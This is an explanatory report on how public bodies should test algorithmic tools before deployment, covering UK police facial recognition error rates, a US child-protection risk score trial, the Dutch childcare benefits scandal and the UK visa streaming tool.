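# What counts as adequate testing before public bodies deploy AI tools

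## What testing can show, and which duties apply

Public bodies use software to help decide whom the police stop, whose benefit claim an inspector checks and which visa application gets a close look. Some of these tools are lists of fixed rules, many are statistical models that developers fit to old records, and the newest are language models like those behind chatbots. Testing a tool before deployment means finding out how often it is wrong, which people it is wrong about, and whether officials decide better with it than without it. The public body that puts a tool into use, called the deployer, often did not build it. Deployers have often done little or no such testing, and courts, inspectors and journalists have then found faults that a test would have caught. Despite this record, it is hard to settle how much a deployer should know before using a tool on people, because withholding a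 useful tool also does harm.

### From a score to an action

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the force used face matching. The force drew up a watchlist of face images, which included people wanted on warrants, suspects and sometimes missing persons. The software reduced each face on the list to a set of measurements. Cameras then filmed the street, and the software picked out the faces of passers-by, measured them in the same way and compared them with those on the list. Each comparison produced a similarity score, and a higher score meant the two images were more likely to show the same person. When a score passed a preset threshold, the system alerted an officer, who looked at the two images. If the officer thought they matched, colleagues nearby could question, search or arrest the person.

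The manufacturer generally suggests the threshold, but most systems let the user change it. The threshold determines how many members of the public an officer considers as possible suspects.

Risk-scoring tools analyse case records rather than faces. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies one used by an American child protection agency. When someone reports a family to a hotline, the tool scores from 1 to 20 how likely the agency is to place the child in foster care within two years. The developers built it from past reports using a form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from many facts about a case. No score automatically triggers action. A team of about five social workers can read the score alongside other information about the family, and then decides whether to send an investigator. A welfare agency might instead set a threshold and send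 every claim that scores above it to a fraud inspector.

The developers used foster care as a stand-in for abuse because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. Risk scores commonly rely on such stand-ins, but a model can predict one well and still be poor at identifying what the agency wants to find.

Tools that sort applications work in much the same way. A score or a set of rules assigns each visa or benefit application to a fast or slow track, which influences how closely an official examines it. Text generation differs because it involves no score or threshold. The Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* lists a trial of AI that summarises case files among the projects the department has funded. An error in such a summary is a false or missing sentence, and it affects the person concerned when an official relies on the summary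 without checking it.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

The two most important measures of a tool that flags people are its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of the people it should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of the people it should not flag that it flags anyway. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tests police facial recognition and calls these rates TPIR and FPIR. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that earlier versions of NeoFace, the software in the South Wales case, had a true positive rate of about 72% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or one passer-by in a thousand.

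A false alert rate of one in a thousand can produce more false alerts than correct ones, even when the system works properly. Suppose 50,000 people walk past the camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system catches 72% of the 20, or about 14 people. It also raises a false alert for 0.1% of the other 49,980, or about 50 people. Of the roughly 64 alerts, only 14, or 22%, are correct, because people who are not on the list outnumber those who are by about 2,500 to one.

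In general, if T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and p the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then:

share of alerts that are right = (T × p) ÷ (T × p + F × (1 − p))

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls this share precision in *Appendix 1* of its AI guidance for forces. It calls the true positive rate recall. The p in the formula depends on the street where the software is used, so it can't be measured by testing the software. The table keeps the crowd at 50,000 and varies the rest. The newer figures are Mansfield's for the version that NPL tested in 2022, at the default threshold.

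| Software | True / false positive rate | Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NeoFace | 72% / 0.1% | 20 | 14.4 | 50.0 | 22% |
| Earlier NeoFace | 72% / 0.1% | 2 | 1.4 | 50.0 | 3% |
| Newer NeoFace, watchlist of 10,000 | 89% / 0.017% | 20 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 68% |
| Newer NeoFace, watchlist of 10,000 | 89% / 0.017% | 2 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 17% |
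| Newer NeoFace, watchlist of 1,000 | 89% / 0.002% | 20 | 17.8 | 1.0 | 95% |

Better software greatly reduces false matches, and so does a shorter watchlist, because each face is compared with fewer others. But even with the newer version of the software, most matches are wrong when hardly anyone on the list walks by.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. In the worked example, the earlier system is right about 99.89% of passers-by, but a system that never raised an alert would be right about 99.96%. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) advises against using accuracy at all for tools that look for rare events.

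No single value of either rate is acceptable for every use. In the College's examples, a false positive that sends anti-burglary leaflets to one postcode too many does little harm, but a false negative that leaves someone at risk of death is very serious. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A lower threshold flags more of the people on the list, but also more people who are not on it.

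### The ladder of tests

A deployer can get these numbers, and what lies behind them, from several kinds of test, which can be roughly ranked by the strength of their evidence. The vendor's own test is the cheapest. It shows that the tool can work somewhere, on data and settings chosen by a vendor with a product to sell. Results from an outside body that compares many products are stronger evidence, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces them for face matching. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST that they had a high-performing algorithm, but still went to NPL to learn how it performed in operational conditions. The College of Policing now expects every force to test each machine-learning tool on the force's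 own data, however much testing the tool has already had.

A laboratory test runs the tool on prepared data with known answers and has no effect on the public. The data must be new to the tool, since a model can do well on the cases it learned from and badly on new ones. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) put people whose faces it had photographed into the crowds at real police deployments, kept them off the live watchlist, and later replayed the footage against watchlists that included them. Because it knew these people were in the footage, it could count misses as well as false alerts. Splitting such data by sex, age or ethnicity gives a bias audit, provided each group is large enough to reveal a difference. No officer judged the matches, so the results do not show what police would have done with the alerts. They also apply to only one version of one product. A rival system needed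 its own report, NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

Risk scores are harder to test this way because the "known answers" come from old case files. A welfare agency knows a fair amount about the claims it investigated but very little about those it approved without investigation. A test on its records therefore partly measures how well the tool reproduces the agency's past judgments about which claims looked suspicious.

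Generated text has no single right answer to check against, so the College suggests comparing it with a person's work. The tool and an experienced member of staff each produce a witness statement from the same interview transcript, and an expert compares the two versions, shown in random order. The force should do this for many transcripts and run the tool several times on each, since its output can vary. The tool has to match existing practice rather than be perfect.

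In shadow running, the tool works on real cases as they come in, but the officials deciding them never see its output. The deployer learns whether live data resemble the test data, how many alerts a day staff would face, and where the tool and officials disagree, but not what officials would do with the output. The College recommends a similar step called beta testing, in which a few officers try the tool on live data but nothing it produces may affect the public. The force must lock the version first, since the tool could otherwise keep changing in untested ways.

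In a live trial, the deployer uses a tool on real people, with real consequences, for a limited period in order to learn from it. This is when the deployer first sees the whole arrangement at work, including operators who trust the tool too much. But "trial" can also describe long and extensive use. South Wales Police used its facial recognition system on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal still described this as an ongoing trial.

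Live trials also have limits. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* states that a force can measure the true positive rate only by putting people on a watchlist itself and sending them through the crowd, because nobody notices a wanted person who walks past without triggering an alert. The number of arrests in a trial also doesn't show how many the same officers would have made without the cameras.

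Measuring how a tool affects people requires a comparison. In a randomised comparison, chance decides which cases or officials get the tool, the rest continue as before, and evaluators look at what happens to people in each group. In its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, the UK government's Evaluation Task Force distinguishes this from technical benchmarking and suggests several ways to do it, such as randomising the date on which users get access. Where randomising is not feasible, evaluators can compare the tool's users with a similar group that does not have it, though this leaves more doubt about what caused any difference. The Task Force also acknowledges that few impact evaluations of AI exist.

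Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which social workers could open the score for some reported families but not others. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Staff consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, yet they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have spent less effort reviewing family history and more on what had changed in the family. A laboratory test could have established that the score predicts foster care, but it would have missed the reduction in injury admissions. An auditor who checked whether staff followed the score might well have concluded that the tool was failing.

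A single trial in one county is limited evidence. The tool's lead developer co-leads the research programme that includes the study, though Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and took their outcomes from hospital records. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the apparent narrowing of gaps in harm between groups was not statistically significant.

The larger difficulty is that a randomised comparison has to be run on the public. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) ranks this method as the most robust, but places it after the decision to roll a tool out further. The best evidence that a tool does any good therefore comes when the tool is already affecting people.

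### What the law requires beforehand

British law imposes duties at the earlier stage, and they fall on the deployer, whatever the vendor has promised. The *Equality Act 2010* forbids discrimination in public functions as well as in services. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, disability or race, and race in the Act includes nationality. Indirect discrimination arises when a body applies the same criterion to everyone, the criterion puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the body cannot show that the criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A risk score that adds points for a nationality could be direct discrimination. Using a single facial recognition threshold for everyone could be indirect discrimination if the software misidentifies members of one ethnic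 group more often than others. An auditor can often find direct discrimination by reading the list of inputs, but finding indirect discrimination requires measuring results for each group. Leaving race out of the data therefore does little to rule out indirect discrimination.

Under the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*, a public authority must, whenever it exercises its functions, "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination, harassment and victimisation; advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not; and foster good relations between them. The characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. A private company that exercises public functions has the same duty. Section 149 does not mention testing.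 *Bridges* considered, among other questions, what the duty requires of a police force with a face-matching system.

Data protection law also requires a body to write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The general rule is Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which the UK keeps in amended form as the UK GDPR. Extensive automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions always counts as high risk, and so does large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against them. For law enforcement, section 64 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* has similar requirements but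 does not list necessity and proportionality separately. Neither text mentions an error rate. A deployer could complete the assessment without ever running the tool, though it would then struggle to know what the risks were.

### What waiting costs

These duties do not specify how much testing is required, and official guidance mostly calls for testing in proportion to a tool's likely impact. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK's Cross Government Testing Community, rules out deploying any system "without adequate testing" and scales the depth of testing to the possible impact. The riskiest tools may need an external audit. The College of Policing's *Introduction* to its guidance on data-driven technologies follows the same principle and says it does not aim to stifle innovation where the likely impact is minimal. Proportionality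 is sensible, but it depends on an estimate of likely harm, which is hard for a deployer to make without having tested the tool.

Delaying a useful tool can also harm people, and the child protection trial gives an estimate of how much. If the effect is real, some children in the control group went to hospital with injuries that the tool would have helped to prevent. The same may be true in the US states that, as Grimon and Mills note, have held back such tools over fears of bias. Those fears were reasonable. Before the trial, the tool could be described as a score built from years of official records, with whatever prejudice they contained, for staff who had minutes to decide, and a harmful tool could fit the same description. A public body has to decide how much evidence it needs before using a tool, when some of that evidence comes only from using it on people and waiting can harm others.

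## 2013 to 2021: the Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand. In the same years it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back sums that many could not pay, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Being foreign raised a claimant's score, but much of the damage came after an official had opened a family's file, and some families were investigated through a process that did not depend on the score. Accounts of the scandal nonetheless often treat the score as its cause.

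### The benefit and the model

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim back part of what they pay for registered childcare. The state covers up to 96% of the cost for a low-income household and 33.3% for a high-income one, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's study of the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so even careful parents may have to return some of the money.

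Paying before checking also makes abuse easier. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been steering the office towards fighting fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case led it to focus on fraud even more.

The fullest description of the model is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on how the office used nationality. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen facts about an application, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each month the model used the scorecard to give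 new applications, and changes to existing ones, a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored.

An employee told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff for a manual check. The office wrote that staff in principle checked all applications scoring above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring ones below that threshold. The two accounts agree if fewer than 100 applications a month usually scored above 0.8.

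One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. In the May 2018 scorecard, the scores for the two possible answers differed by nine points. The regulator published only that row of the scorecard, so it is hard to tell how much nine points mattered. The office's director said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score but could never produce a high score by itself.

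The official who received a selected case could not see which indicators had raised its score. The office could withhold payment during the check and usually asked the parent for documents. If the documents were in order, it paid the benefit with any arrears. Up to this point, a wrong flag meant a delay and paperwork, which was hard on a family with a childcare bill to pay but would seldom ruin them financially.

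### From a check to a debt

The repayment rule was far more dangerous. Amnesty International reports that the office could reclaim all the benefit a family had received, and stop future payments, over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share. Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on childcare and each fall €100 short on their own contribution. The family on the 96% rate has received €11,520 and the family on the 33.3% rate about €4,000. The office could demand all of it back from either, so the poorer family, on the 96% rate, would owe nearly three times as much for the same mistake.

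Such a family would need to repay in instalments, but the office refused instalments to anyone it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Amnesty reports, based on the later parliamentary inquiry, that the office applied this label by default, without checking, to supposed fraudsters who had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. If the office reclaimed everything, a family on the 96% rate would owe more than €3,000 after about €3,100 of childcare, while a family on the 33.3% rate would do so only after about €9,000. The office also had an incentive to be strict, because it had to show that its fraud work recovered enough money to cover its costs.

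Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer. An official who had found an unsigned contract could have told the parent, even though officials did not know why the model had picked a case.

Other families came under suspicion through a separate team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), which the tax authority set up in 2013 to find people who organised benefit fraud, often through childcare providers. CAF worked from tips, such as reports of implausible records of childminders' hours or several claimants logging in from one internet address. Staff then pulled data on every parent connected with the tip, including first and second nationalities, to see how alike the parents were.

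In two cases from 2014, the office went further and listed every childcare benefit applicant of one nationality. The first case began with a tip about false tax deductions for 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The tax authority suspected that somebody was exploiting these people, yet the benefits office searched for all claimants with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The office then did its own analysis and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In the second case, two identity numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. The office listed all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit over seven months, judged 246 of them risky and decided to write to them.

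CAF sometimes looked up the model's scores to add detail to a tip. The tax authority told the regulator that CAF did not use them to pick its cases.

### What the investigators concluded

In July 2020 the Dutch parliament appointed an inquiry committee, which published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December. According to Amnesty, the committee concluded that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. Amnesty also relies on the committee's work for its account of the €3,000 rule and the pressure to recover costs.

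The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined the narrower question of whether the office was allowed to use nationality as it did, and found three breaches of data protection law. The office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which have no bearing on entitlement, and still held them for 110,000 people in January 2020. It had also used citizenship in the model and nationality in its searches for organised fraud. The regulator judged both these uses to be discriminatory as well as unlawful.

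The regulator objected to the indicator because entitlement depends on lawful residence. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian parent with a valid permit have the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent, but the model raised both their scores. The office could have asked whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen with a registration, or someone else with a permit. The regulator expected such an indicator to predict entitlement more accurately, but it based this on the law and did not measure it.

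Computable reported that the regulator fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million in November 2021. The ministry had already accepted the regulator's conclusions, as the state secretary reminded parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

The regulator and Amnesty disagree about whether there was racial discrimination. The regulator did not find enough evidence of it, partly because the office had not combined nationality with other data, such as country of birth, that would point to ethnic origin. Amnesty calls the use of the indicator racial profiling and infers that whoever designed or used the model assumed foreigners were more likely to cheat.

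The documents on the model do not fully support that inference. The office removed citizenship in October 2018, after training showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The model may have used it until then only because it did help, and an incorrect application is not necessarily fraudulent. Still, someone had to choose citizenship as a possible input, and the training examples may have reflected where officials had previously looked for errors. The fraud searches are better evidence for Amnesty's charge, because officials themselves chose which nationality to search for.

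The regulator took years to establish these facts. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator in a letter that it held no second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The scorecard in use at the time included citizenship. The office's director did not correct the letter until April 2019. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said that the tax authority had misled investigators several times and had not always told the truth straight away.

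### The victims and the model's share

The government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, after assessing nearly 70,000. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. A recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion for this basic compensation.

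The number of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. If these sources are right, the real number is below 24,000. The ministry is not asking for the money back. Assessors also wrongly rejected some parents at first. Of the recognised parents, 14,805 had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after the full assessment.

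The government wants to settle all compensation claims by the end of 2027, but the foundation that most parents choose for claims of further damage was closing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The state's liability may also grow. After a victim's children sued, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. In December 2026, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

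The official count does not separate parents the model picked out from those who came under suspicion in other ways. Amnesty describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal, and a rough calculation supports "small". At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent staff about 8,400 cases from 2013 to the end of 2019. Even if each case had led to a different victim, they would make up less than a fifth of the official total, or about a third if NRC's sources are right, and many of those applications were presumably in order. However, the figure of 100 comes from a single employee, and staff may have checked more in some months.

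In January 2021 the cabinet admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated. The model treated dual nationals as Dutch, so its citizenship indicator cannot explain why they were investigated more often. Other indicators may have been proxies for a foreign background, or the difference may have come from the fraud searches, which did include second nationalities.

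### What the office tested

The regulator obtained training results and eight scorecards, dated from March 2016 to April 2019. Each time the office retrained the model, it could see which indicators still helped to predict incorrect applications, and it dropped those that did not. It removed citizenship this way. The procedure was a test of sorts, but it measured only whether an indicator helped prediction, so it would not have removed citizenship if citizenship had still predicted errors.

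The office has no documentation of the model's training before March 2016. The tax authority says that citizenship was in the model from 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this. There is no record of any testing before launch. Amnesty found that the tax authority did not assess the risks to human rights before using the model. The General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a duty to write an impact assessment, applied only from May 2018, when the model had been running for five years.

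In its account of the model's use, the regulator does not describe any comparison of wrong selections between groups or any follow-up of the families selected. The National Ombudsman opened an investigation into the office's risk profiles in February 2018 but dropped it that December.

The model was a list of facts with points attached. It was a black box, as Amnesty calls it, to parents and the officials handling their cases, but for the office it was about as easy to inspect as a statistical model gets. Each new scorecard was fixed once training finished, so the office had at least eight chances to test one before using it.

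### What a comparison of wrong flags would have exposed

The simplest test doesn't require knowing which applications were correct, and it affects no family. A tester takes a month's applications, changes only the citizenship field, runs the scorecard again and compares the two lists of cases selected for checking. Anyone on only one list is there because of citizenship. This test would have shown how the nine points affected who was selected.

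Comparing false positive rates takes more work. Staff already examined the applications the model flagged, so they could have counted how many turned out to be correct. To estimate how many correct applications each group had, they would also have had to check a random sample of all applications without seeing the model's scores.

Suppose this had shown that the model wrongly flagged 45 of 90,000 correct applications from Dutch citizens and 15 of 10,000 from other people. These numbers are invented, but they are about the right size for a tool that selects 100 cases a month. The overall false positive rate would be 0.06%, which looks excellent. But the rate would be 0.05% for Dutch citizens and 0.15% for everyone else, so a foreigner with a correct application would be three times as likely to face a check. With so few wrong flags in a month, the tester would need to pool several months of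 results before trusting the difference.

Repeating the comparison after October 2018 would have shown whether removing citizenship from the model had made a difference. Where a family lives, or how far it travels to childcare, can still partly indicate citizenship.

Amnesty reports that the scandal disproportionately affected people with low incomes or an immigrant background. But the repayment rule could have caused the difference by income even if the model had flagged rich and poor families equally often, because poorer families had received more benefit and so had more to repay. Comparing how often the model wrongly flagged families at different income levels would have shown whether it added to the problem.

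Comparing false positive rates would have shown how much more often foreigners' applications were wrongly flagged. The office could still have argued that these applications really did contain more errors, and that catching those errors meant wrongly flagging more foreigners. The comparison would not have refuted this argument, but the office would have had to explain why it did not use an indicator closer to entitlement, such as the one the regulator later described.

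### Testing the process around the model

None of these comparisons would have caught the repayment rule, because any test of the model has to use the office's own definition of an incorrect application. If an unsigned contract makes an application incorrect, flagging that family counts as a success. A family that lost €11,520 over a €100 shortfall would count as a true positive. The model could have been perfectly accurate for every nationality and income group and still have exposed families to this rule.

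A tester would have had to follow cases to their end to find the fault. For each of a few hundred selected files, the tester would have recorded the size of the error, the amount the office demanded, how long it withheld payment, whether its letters named the missing document and whether it allowed instalments. The demand in the example above is 115 times the error, and a few files like that would have been enough to cause alarm.

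Before the model selected anyone, the office could have found much of this without a live trial by using old files to work out what its rules would demand from each family. Shadow running would have missed the problem because it stops before any official acts on a flag. Officials' silence would have been harder to catch in advance because it shows only in letters, phone calls and parents' experience of real cases.

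A random sample would have helped here too. If the tester had mixed unselected applications into the officials' pile without marking them, the results would have shown how often ordinary families failed the same scrutiny. A high failure rate would have shown that the office's definition of an incorrect application covered many honest people.

Even this would have missed families who came in through the fraud team, because it starts with the model's selections. To find them, a tester would have had to start with the repayment demands and trace each one back to what first drew attention to the family. This would also have shown how much of the harm came through the model.

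The office might not have acted on such results. In 2016 and 2017 four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman found the office's treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh. A test before launch would have come when it was easier to change course. But the office was under pressure to show how much money it recovered, and by that measure a demand for €11,520 over a €100 shortfall would count as a success. Someone with no stake in the recoveries would have had to decide before the test what counted as a failure.

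## 2015 to 2020: the UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 to August 2020 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red for risk. An official then decided each application. An applicant's nationality could worsen the rating, as in the Dutch benefits model, but a minister had authorised the Home Office to treat some nationalities differently. The Home Office maintained that the tool only sorted applications. Whether that was true depends on how the ratings affected officials' decisions. The department's refusal figures were a poor guide to this because the rating also determined how closely officials examined each application.

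### How the tool chose a colour

The clearest public accounts come from the independent borders inspectorate, which visited the visa centres in Croydon and Istanbul in 2016 and 2017. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes how the tool worked through a series of yes/no questions about each applicant. A green rating meant low risk, usually with evidence that the person had kept to visa conditions before. Amber meant that the evidence was thin or evenly balanced. Red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely, so the rating was partly a forecast of what the Home Office's own officials would decide.

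Staff adjusted the questions using feedback from decision makers and data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. Croydon staff recalled that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some green cases amber and created extra work. Running the altered questions on the previous week's applications would have revealed this before it affected any applicant.

By 2019 the tool was a database that gave points for nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, reason for travel and travel history, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). It also used a year's data on immigration abuses by groups of similar applicants. Applicants whose nationality was on a list of "suspect" nationalities automatically got a red rating, and for everyone else nationality could still contribute to a red or amber rating, according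 to *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020). The Home Office kept the list secret and did not reveal how much each factor counted.

### What the colour changed

The table gives Bolt's figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017, with the number of decisions managers expected a fully trained official to make each day.

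| Rating | Applications | Share refused | Expected decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 |

These targets allowed about six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Staff could also carry out extra checks on amber and red applications by verifying documents, telephoning employers or interviewing the applicant's sponsor.

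Officials also had a reason to follow the tool's colour rating. By 2019 they needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when no adverse information had come up. Under the instructions, refusals of green cases "should be minimal". Yet separate guidance on the tool warned managers not to set expected grant rates for each colour, because this might create unconscious bias.

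Red applications made up 27% of Croydon's total and 74% of its refusals. A good tool would produce this gap by identifying weak applications, but a poor tool could also produce it by leading officials to examine red applications more closely. For applications to settle in the UK, Croydon granted 72% of those rated red and 62.5% of those rated amber, the reverse of what the ratings implied. Bolt gives no case numbers, though, and there may have been very few.

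In 2017 Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". He was particularly concerned about green applications, because managers did not have to review decisions to grant them. The Home Office accepted three of his five recommendations in full and two in part, but strongly rejected the suggestion that the tool might be making decisions. Two years later, officials were granting 99.5% of green and 55% of red visit applications from Africa. Bolt watched an official grant two linked red applications and was satisfied that red did not mean automatic refusal. He was less sure that officials considered every green application on its merits.

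### The legal challenge

In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. In Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the claimants' barristers summarise the case for direct race discrimination, which was that applicants with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and that officials treated them with more scepticism, took longer over their applications and refused them more often.

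The Home Office argued that the law allowed it to treat nationalities differently. The Equality Act lets a minister authorise this in immigration decisions, and the authorisation in force permitted a "more rigorous examination" of applications from certain nationalities. Foxglove replied that the authorisation covered only how closely applications were examined, and that the tool's colour rating had also influenced the decision. It blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

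Foxglove relied on the gap in grant rates and on the 2017 inspection. UK Human Rights Blog says the inspection found that the tool had become a de facto decision maker, but Bolt wrote only that there was a risk of this. The blog also compares the 99.5% grant rate for green African applications in 2019 with Croydon's 48.59% for red ones in 2017. Croydon's 2017 rate for green applications was 96.36%, so the gap was still very large.

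The claimants also argued that the tool was irrational, which in English public law means roughly that no reasonable authority would have used it. "Adverse events" could put a nationality on the "suspect" list, and these included visa refusals as well as overstaying or illegal working. A red rating led to more refusals, which could then keep the nationality on the list. Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy director, called this bias "self-amplifying", quoted in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. Foxglove added that the Home Office had not completed the required data protection impact assessment.

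The department said that it "complies fully" with the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Immigrants' rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm*. It had already told inspectors that the colour was only "an indicative risk rating" and that officials assessed the evidence themselves. A senior manager had also defended the tool as better than relying on officials' local knowledge, which could embed poor practice and produce inconsistent decisions. This argument is reasonable because a written scoring rule is easier to examine than an official's hunch, but outsiders could not examine this rule because the department kept it secret.

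No court ruled on any of this. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes much of their letter. The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality "with an open mind", but the home secretary did not accept the allegations. The lawyers wrote that the department had already stopped using the tool for many types of visa, and that low application numbers during the pandemic made this a good time for a redesign. According to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*, they also promised equality and data protection impact assessments and a finished redesign by 30 October.

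Patel said the decision "effectively concedes the claim". Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm. The case stopped the tool but did not settle whether a minister's authorisation can cover a rating that influences a visa decision.

### How a rating can confirm itself

An invented example shows how the feedback loop could work. Two nationalities each have 1,000 applicants, and 10% of each group are ineligible. The tool rates the first group green and the second red. With light checks on the green group, officials catch 30% of the ineligible and wrongly refuse nobody. With heavy checks on the red group, they catch 80% of the ineligible but also wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible.

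| | Green group, light checks | Red group, heavy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Ineligible and refused | 30 | 80 |
| Eligible but refused | 0 | 45 |
| Total refused | 30 (3%) | 125 (12.5%) |
| Ineligible but admitted | 70 | 20 |

The two groups are equally risky, but officials refuse the red group about four times as often. Anyone who tests the ratings against past refusals will conclude that they work well. If the tool had rated the groups the other way round, officials would have refused the other group more often, and those ratings would have passed the test too. The 45 people wrongly refused also count as successes for the tool in this test.

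In this example the bias sustains itself but doesn't grow, because the red group's refusal rate stays at 12.5% as long as the checks stay the same. The bias would grow if officials became more suspicious of the red group. If they wrongly refused 10% of its eligible applicants instead of 5%, total refusals would rise from 125 to 170.

The problem would remain even if eligibility rates really did differ between nationalities. If 20% of the red group were ineligible, heavy checks would refuse all 200 of those people. The refusal record would then make the red group look nearly seven times as risky as the green group, when it was only twice as risky.

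The Home Office also used data on what visitors did after arrival, which can partly correct the error. Suppose every ineligible person admitted later breaks the rules, and the department records every breach. Refusals and breaches then total 100 for the green group and 145 for the red group. The extra 45 in the red group are all eligible people who were wrongly refused. If the department records only half the breaches, the totals are 65 and 135, and the red group again looks about twice as risky.

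Wrong refusals were also likely to stay on the record. Bolt notes that people refused a visitor visa could not use administrative review, the Home Office's process for correcting caseworkers' errors.

The department compared ratings with decisions in an internal review in September 2018. The reviewers found that officials had granted 65% of red and 88% of amber applications from India, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". But they were judging the tool by decisions that it may have influenced. If officials had refused every red application because of its rating, the red ratings would have looked accurate even if they were wrong.

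### A sample decided without the rating

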